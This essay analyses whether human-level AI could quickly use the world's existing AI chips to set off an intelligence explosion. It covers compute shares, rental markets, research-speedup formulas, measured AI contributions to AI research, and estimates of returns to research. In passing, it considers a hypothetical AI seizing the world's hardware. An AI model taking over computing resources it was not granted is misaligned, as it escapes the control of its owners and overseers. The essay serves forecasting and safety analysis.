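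Companies use many of the other chips to recommend posts and advertisements. The program that chooses posts for an Instagram feed is a large neural network of the same general type as a language model. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its AI chips about equally between recommendations and frontier AI. Smaller companies use chips to train their own models or run free ones, and others use them for biology, robotics, and generating images and sound.

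OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter, but it says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies.

These shares limit how much a developer could gain by taking over other people's chips. OpenAI, with 11% of the total, could have increased its computing power at most ninefold. The possible gain will shrink if the leading companies keep expanding faster than everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow 33% faster than the total each year. Within five years they have about 80%, and taking the rest would increase their computing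 power by only a quarter.

### Are any chips spare?

Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than the supply of chips. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

Epoch AI also estimated the demand for AI if other programmers used it as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips could have supplied about 6 billion per second for typical coding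 requests, but only 500 million for very long ones.

These figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens. A small model can use much less computation per token than a large one, so if people were switching to smaller models, growth in tokens would overstate growth in demand for hardware.

Rental prices give more direct evidence. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. But in November, contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10%, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply and said it did not mean demand was weakening. Brokers have nevertheless noticed AI startups quietly trying to get rid of capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers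 They Don’t Need*.

Most of the world's computing hardware seems to be busy, and a few unwanted servers don't amount to the large idle stock in the software-limited case. Anyone who wanted to run human-level AI on the busy hardware would have to displace something else. Much of that is weaker AI, though, and customers would often be glad to have the better model. The harder problem for an intelligence explosion is that those customers would mostly use it for their own work, which might be accounting or customer service instead of AI research.

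### How quickly could the chips change hands?

A developer could put a new model on its own chips fairly quickly, as it already does when it replaces an old one. Getting other companies' chips would take longer because of contracts. SemiAnalysis found that, for most of 2026, buyers tied up almost all new capacity in contracts of up to five years. SpaceX's contracts are more flexible because either side can end them with 90 days' notice (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

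Large transfers do happen. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from SpaceX, a competitor. It has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that the agreement also covered part of Colossus 2 and could cost up to $15 billion a year.

Governments can also restrict who uses the hardware. New American rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, whose operators are now seeking new tenants for about 300 megawatts of capacity. A government that considered human-level AI a military asset could also stop chips in its territory from running another country's model. The world's hardware would then be divided by country, and the first developer might get only one country's share.

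Mixed hardware is a smaller obstacle for the leading companies. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's, but Anthropic already uses all three. Memory is harder to work around. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes could hold about 3% of them. Personal computers add a lot to the world's total arithmetic capacity but would add little to the number of large models the world could run.

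Slow connections between data centres would hinder training a model much more than running copies of it. Chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Each copy of a finished model can run on one rack or less, and copies can work together by sending each other text. A million copies writing 35 tokens per second each would produce about 140 megabytes of text per second, roughly what a fast home internet connection can carry.

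Rental prices reflect the same difference. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said in late November that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that Musk was also trying to rent outside capacity to run Grok, so that SpaceX could train models on all of the Colossus 2 capacity it had not rented out.

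Whether AI developers could outbid the hardware's present users depends on how much hardware each mind needs. SpaceX was offering to rent out Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, for about $5 an hour each. On Carlsmith's estimate of the brain, one such chip running at peak speed could run two minds, at $2.50 an hour each. If those minds did the work of skilled researchers, their developers could outbid almost anyone. On the median estimate that Grace used, one mind would need 500 chips and cost $2,500 an hour, so most present uses would continue.

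Renting all 40 million H100-equivalents at $5 an hour would cost about $1.75 trillion a year. The real price would be higher, because owners would raise their rents as the cheapest capacity ran out, and some present uses are worth much more than $5 an hour. An AI that seized the hardware, as in the scenario Grace started from, would not pay these prices, but it would still face the technical limits. A voluntary switch of the whole stock would probably take months or years, and much of it might never switch.

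### An overhang on chips already in use

A developer could suddenly run many more copies of a model without acquiring any chips. Suppose it uses all of its million H100-equivalents to run 100,000 copies. If its researchers find a way to run the same model with a tenth of the computation, those chips can run a million copies. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world would take about two and a half years to acquire ten times as many chips.

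So there can be an overhang even when chips are busy. It depends on how much work the chips could do with better software, which can change much faster than the number of chips.

Some improvements work on existing models immediately. For example, Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding increases the total output of the same chips by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. Others require a new design, so the developer has to train a new model first. That could add months, though the chips used for training would also become available afterward.

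Large gains don't create a sudden overhang if they arrive steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 a year, or about 1.24 a month. Developers and customers can adjust to that as it happens, and customers may use the extra capacity themselves. According to Parekh, rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Token prices may have fallen for reasons other than more efficient models, but cheaper AI didn't leave chips without users in this case.

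A tenfold improvement in a single month, however, would give the developer extra capacity that no customers were waiting to use, and the developer could give it to AI research before anyone else claimed it. An AI that was good at research would make such improvements more likely, which is why this kind of overhang matters most for an intelligence explosion.

### Would faster development prevent an overhang?

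Some people who worry about AI have argued that developing it quickly is safer. If the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's hardware, no single discovery can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of powerful copies. People then have time to get used to each level of AI before the next one arrives. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023.

People most often use this argument to oppose pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on improving AI during which chips keep getting better. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with far more computing power than before, and AI might very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers would have had less time to study the most advanced models, and society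 less time to adapt to them.

AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no clear example. Land speed records came closest, but the rapid catch-up didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. A reader objected on AI Impacts' blog that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is reasonable, and the historical search can't rule out an overhang in a technology that depends so heavily on one input.

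A longer pause would create a larger overhang. If the computing stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would increase by about 60% in six months and almost 120-fold in five years. Growth would probably slow during a long pause, because companies buy chips expecting better AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run models. The chips would stay in use, but developers could switch them back to training when the pause ended.

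Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for building AI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI needing much of the world's hardware might be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand AIs to run where there had been one. If only training requires all that hardware, the end of training creates an overhang anyway. They also think that building AIs faster does nothing to solve the problem of making them care about what their designers want.

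The claim about efficiency is supported by comparing a data centre that uses as much power as a small city with a person who uses as much as a large light bulb. This is weaker evidence for an overhang on existing chips than it seems, because part of the difference comes from how much electricity a chip uses for each operation, which new software can't change.

Their main reply still succeeds against the claim that speed prevents an overhang. But the amount of hardware matters too, because after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a hundred times as many chips would still run a hundred times as many copies. Someone could therefore accept their reply and still worry about a long pause that didn't limit chip production. Limiting chip production during the pause would address that worry.

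Faster development has also increased the supply of hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman warned about an overhang, then went on to build dramatically more hardware. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was saying OpenAI and others "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Sandberg had considered two remedies for an overhang in 2010. He expected that solving the software problem sooner would be very hard, and he doubted anyone would want to slow the growth of hardware.

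## How much would a large population of AI minds speed up AI research?

Suppose the owners of the world's AI chips did hand them over to human-level software. The next step in the hardware argument, premise 5, is that the resulting minds would speed up AI research. Economists who model research often assume that its speed depends on the number of researchers raised to some power, which gives a simple formula:

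research speed = (1 + N/R)^λ

N is the number of AI researchers and R is the number of human researchers. A speed of 1 is the pace the humans would manage alone. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), describes how well the work divides among many researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double the speed, and if it were 0, extra researchers would make no difference.

The exponent is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. If ten researchers each pick one of ten equally promising ideas at random, they will try about 6.5 different ideas on average. A hundred researchers choosing the same way would almost certainly try all ten, so ten times the staff would cover only about one and a half times as many ideas. Researchers can avoid some of this duplication by talking to each other, but that takes time.

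Some steps also have to happen in order. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, and the design of each depends on the results of the last, it will take ten weeks however many people join. Sandberg guesses in *Why early singularities are softer* that ten times as many people couldn't do ten years' work in one year. This is consistent with the formula, since with a λ of 0.4 they would do about two and a half years' work.

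### From 6% faster to 28 times faster

Suppose there are 10,000 human researchers and λ is 0.4. Using her median brain estimate, Grace calculated that the hardware of 2015 could run at most 1,500 AI minds. Adding them would make research 1.15^0.4, or about 1.06, times as fast, so a discovery that would have taken a year would arrive three weeks sooner. On the same brain estimate, the hardware at the end of 2025 could run 40,000 minds, which would make research about 1.9 times as fast. On Carlsmith's estimate, it could run 40 million, which would make research about 28 times as fast, and a year's research would take 13 days.

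| AI researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (2015, median brain estimate) | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 40,000 (end of 2025, median) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 (end of 2026, median) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 40 million (end of 2025, Carlsmith) | 12 | 28 | 145 |
| 100 million (end of 2026, Carlsmith) | 16 | 40 | 250 |

Whether the speed-up is modest or enormous depends largely on which brain estimate is right. With the hardware of late 2026 and an exponent λ of 0.4, the two estimates give speeds of 2.6 and 40. Because of the exponent, a thousandfold difference in the number of minds becomes a 15-fold difference in speed. But the exponent is also uncertain. For 100 million minds, raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 makes as much difference as switching between the two brain estimates.

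### Where the inputs come from

Forethought's follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives figures for both R and λ. Its example is an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs, for a total of 30,000 AIs, which implies about 1,000 human researchers. An R of 10,000 therefore represents ten such companies. If one company with 1,000 researchers had all 40,000 minds, the formula would give a speed of 4.4 instead of 1.9. This scenario may be more realistic than one where everyone pools their efforts, because competing companies keep secrets and repeat each other's work.

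The paper uses an exponent, λ, of 0.6 for the effect of adding researchers in parallel. It halves this to 0.3 on the assumption that about half of software progress comes from thinking and the rest from computing power for experiments, which would not grow. Its range for the combined exponent is 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.15, 40 million minds would make research only 3.5 times as fast. According to the paper, "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence its results.

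A single exponent is unlikely to hold for groups of every size. With a λ of 0.4, 1,000 researchers achieve 2.5 times as much as 100, which seems reasonable. But the same exponent makes those 1,000 researchers equal to one person working 16 times as fast, which seems far too low for a group that could cover every specialism in the field. This suggests that the exponent starts high and falls as the group grows. Going from 10,000 researchers to 40 million is a 4,000-fold increase, far beyond anything in the history of research, so the figure of 28 could easily be too high.

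In a survey that the Forethought paper cites, five researchers estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up if a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each thought 30 times as fast. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they were asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. If software accounts for half of all progress, these means correspond to software progress 10 and 28 times as fast. The sample was very small, and the estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked.

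The paper also suggests considering the reverse case, a company with a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. Anyone who expects progress there to almost stop has some reason to expect a large gain from the opposite change. The gain could still be much smaller than the loss, since a company that already has plenty of researchers may benefit less from adding more.

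After comparing several methods, the paper estimates that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It keeps the estimate low partly because, by the time AI can do all the research, weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements and some of the speed-up would already have happened.

### Faster thinkers and better ones

The formula treats every mind as one more average researcher. Forethought's model separates the number of minds from how fast they think. In this model, thirty times as many minds make research 2.8 times as fast, while the same number of minds thinking thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast, because they also finish sequential steps sooner. Getting that larger speedup from minds of ordinary speed would take about 290 times as many of them.

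Working around the clock has a similar effect. An AI that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If this is equivalent to thinking 4.2 times as fast, the same model implies that research would go about twice as fast.

AIs doing research would have other advantages that a head count leaves out. A company could run a thousand copies of its best model, which it can't do with its best scientist. If one copy works out how to diagnose a failing training run, the developer can train the others to do it too. A reader of Grace's article suggested that coordination might be the main limit on what a group can achieve. Emulated minds could test new ways of organising themselves, then copy the best ones to everybody. The Forethought paper adds that AIs might share their internal calculations directly instead of putting everything into words.

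On the other hand, copies may share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the errors in a piece of code. Three reviewers whose mistakes were independent would together miss less than 3%, but three copies that overlook the same kinds of error could still miss 30%. Many copies with poor judgment about which ideas to pursue could also use a lot of computing power on bad ones.

This makes the quality of the minds especially valuable. Suppose the chips could run either 40 million ordinary minds or 400,000 better minds that each needed 100 times as much computation. With a λ of 0.4, 40 million ordinary minds would give a speed of 28, while 400,000 would give 4.4. Running the better minds would therefore be faster if they made progress more than about six times as fast as 400,000 ordinary ones.

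Forethought's estimates also suggest that a developer with a large population of AI researchers would often do better to improve them than to add more. If the developer finds a way to train models twice as efficiently and uses it to train a more capable model, the paper estimates that the improvement is worth about as much as running four times as many copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a little over three times as many, and studies of human productivity suggest nearly six. These conversions are speculative.

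### How much of the research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less time than the staff worked.

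If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, N/R would be 3.1, and a λ of 0.4 would give a speed of about 1.8. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and people who build infrastructure.

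Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, gave newer figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

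These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may avoid assigning work that they expect an agent to get wrong. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was unclear.

According to the September report, people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Agents were more useful for technical support, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. In mid-August, the company's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers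 were using $23,000 a day by November.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and perfectly, the same staff would finish only about 1.35 times as fast as they would without Claude.

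AI's judgment is improving too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research involves long chains of such choices. If each choice were independent and had a 64% chance of a match, Claude would match a person on five in a row only about 11% of the time. But a different choice doesn't necessarily ruin the research, since researchers often recover from bad choices.

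### Why code is a poor measure of research

The largest reported increases are in the amount of code engineers produce. According to VibeCodeHQ, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as engineers had between 2021 and 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing Anthropic's securities filing, reports that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter.

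Research did not go 45 times as fast. An engineer who used to spend half the day writing code, and now writes it 45 times as fast, would get work done not quite twice as fast overall. When code is easier to produce, it is also worth less on average, because people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. OpenAI likewise warns that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that the tasks AI is worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

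Staff estimates are lower than the code figures but may still be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, which VibeCodeHQ also reports, the median estimate was that the company's most capable model let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. In a controlled experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much they help now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

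### Has AI progress as a whole sped up?

The best public evidence about overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

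METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

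*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

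Anthropic had been slightly more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and acknowledging that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

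Another possible explanation is that one unusually good family of models made progress look faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that a large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay's version also includes a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's.

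Tests may also exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took forecasts extrapolated from test scores of the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's finding could still be right, because scores can be too high throughout and still rise faster than before. But twice the progress on tests could mean much less than twice the progress on messier work.

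### How much extra labour does a doubling imply?

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has probably multiplied researchers' productivity by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and more training computation, and researchers mainly speed up the software. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only software gets faster, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three for the software speedup.

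Improving software takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so that research speed is proportional to the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when progress is fast, which brings Cotra's estimate for late 2026 to perhaps ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

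Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten researchers would achieve less than one researcher working ten times as fast. With the combined exponent of 0.3 from Forethought's paper, the same twofold to threefold gain in software progress would take 10 to 39 times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

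This gives a rough check on the brain estimates. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to run 2,400 minds on Grace's median estimate. If the company has 1,000 researchers, even the lower end of Cotra's range would require about 9,000 more working at ordinary speed. Anthropic's hardware has grown since, but much of it serves customers or trains models. So AI probably already does more research per unit of computation than the median estimate suggests. With an exponent of 0.4, the requirement would fall to about 4,700 and the evidence would be weaker.

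### Research that needs little besides thinking

Mathematics shows how far research by AI can go when it needs few experiments. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but said Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

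The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so it's hard to count this one as the work of a few extra average researchers. It's a good example of why the quality of AI minds can matter more than their number.

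Having many copies also helps when the problems are separate. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, usually with one prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%), according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Copies working on different problems don't have to wait for each other, so λ could be close to 1 until the problems run out. People still have to check any results that a computer can't. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts a day after release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

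AI research includes some work of this kind, such as finding a faster way to do a calculation that a computer can test in seconds. But a new training method may seem sound in theory and fail in practice, or work in a small model and not in a large one, and reasoning cannot fully replace the training run needed to find out.

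## Would faster AI research keep accelerating itself?

Premise 6, the last step of the hardware argument, is that AI research would keep accelerating after the first jump in speed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the third takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. The number of copies keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

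Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but two copies finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four copies finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In this example, progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

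### The condition for acceleration

Let H be the computing stock, which stays fixed, and let A be algorithmic efficiency, measured here as the number of minds that each unit of hardware can run. The number of minds is then A × H. A standard model from the economics of research gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = k(AH)^λ A^(−β)

Here k is a constant and λ is the parallelisation exponent. The new quantity, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the same research effort produces 2^β times less growth. Collecting the two powers of A gives:

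growth rate of A = kH^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows down if they are below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The table shows how far the two cases diverge if the first doubling takes a month in both.

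| Improvement in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 7.5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 11 months | 20 months | 5.3 years |
| Billionfold (30 doublings) | 13 months | 2.5 years | 16 years |

The amount of hardware affects only the starting speed. With a thousand times as much hardware, research would start 63 times as fast in the first case and 11 times as fast in the last, but each doubling in the last case would still take 11% longer than the one before. So a vast population of minds does not by itself imply an explosion. Changing the estimate of how much computation a brain needs has the same effect as changing H. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^18, there are a thousand times as many minds at the start, but r stays the same.

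Research that starts fast can still take a long time to slow down. If r is 0.7 and there is a thousand times as much hardware, efficiency would have to improve ten-million-fold before research slowed to the speed it would have started at without the extra hardware.

How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on λ as well as r. Forethought's example of r = 0.7 ignores duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, including the gains from better and more plentiful hardware.

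### Ideas can get harder to find without stopping acceleration

Research productivity has fallen in many fields. In work that Thorstad cites, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 18-fold in the semiconductor industry between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept chips improving on schedule by spending far more on research. Productivity fell even further in drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

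Thorstad treats such declines as evidence against an intelligence explosion. They show that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is above λ. The chip figures suggest that β was well below λ. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the transistor doublings by the research doublings gives an r of about 5. Forethought reports similar estimates by Davidson, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though it says they may be somewhat too high.

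Better chips couldn't do all the work of designing and making their successors, so people had to supply the extra effort. If the chips could have done it all, an r of 5 would have meant very rapid acceleration. The hardware argument depends on AI being able to supply the extra effort for software, where r is less certain.

### How fast is AI getting more efficient?

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This follows from the equation, because efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. Estimating r therefore requires measuring both growth rates.

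*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compiles four measurements of efficiency. The last row of the table is a newer figure from Epoch AI. The right-hand column divides each growth rate by the recent growth in research staff at leading AI companies, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.4-fold a year. Both rates are logarithmic, so a fourfold improvement counts as twice as much growth as a twofold one.

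| What became cheaper | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to a given level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training an image-recognition program to a given level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Running open models at a given score on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training, counting only changes that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
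| Reaching a given benchmark score, in dollars | 13-fold | 3.0 |

These values of r are rough, partly because the staff figure covers the years since late 2022, while some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012. They still show how much r depends on the choice of measurement.

The third row is the most relevant to the hardware argument because it covers the cost of running a model and excludes improvements in hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred its figure from the prices of a few open models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

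The highest figure, an r of 3, is Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026. It includes savings from cheaper chips as well as better software, so it is best read as an upper limit for this method.

The lowest figure comes from a different study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and only a factor of 2.6 from everything else. The distinction matters because training runs could not keep growing in an explosion on existing hardware. Researchers might find more improvements that suit the present scale, but the historical record is weaker evidence of how quickly they would do so than the headline figures suggest.

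### Estimates of the returns to research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.89 for language models.

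All of these measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that r is higher when improvements in what AI can do are included, and put it between about 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing during past software progress.

Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time:

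| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training can also produce more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

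The final estimate is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out the second row, which doubles r, would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to 0.6, which implies that progress would slow down rather than accelerate. That doubling relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

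Tadepalli objects to treating research as the sum of what individual minds contribute. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, some of which only people can currently do. AI can take over more tasks or do its existing ones with less computation, and lasting acceleration requires both to happen fast enough. The tasks left to people hold up research if AI only becomes more efficient, and as AI takes over more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work unless its efficiency also improves.

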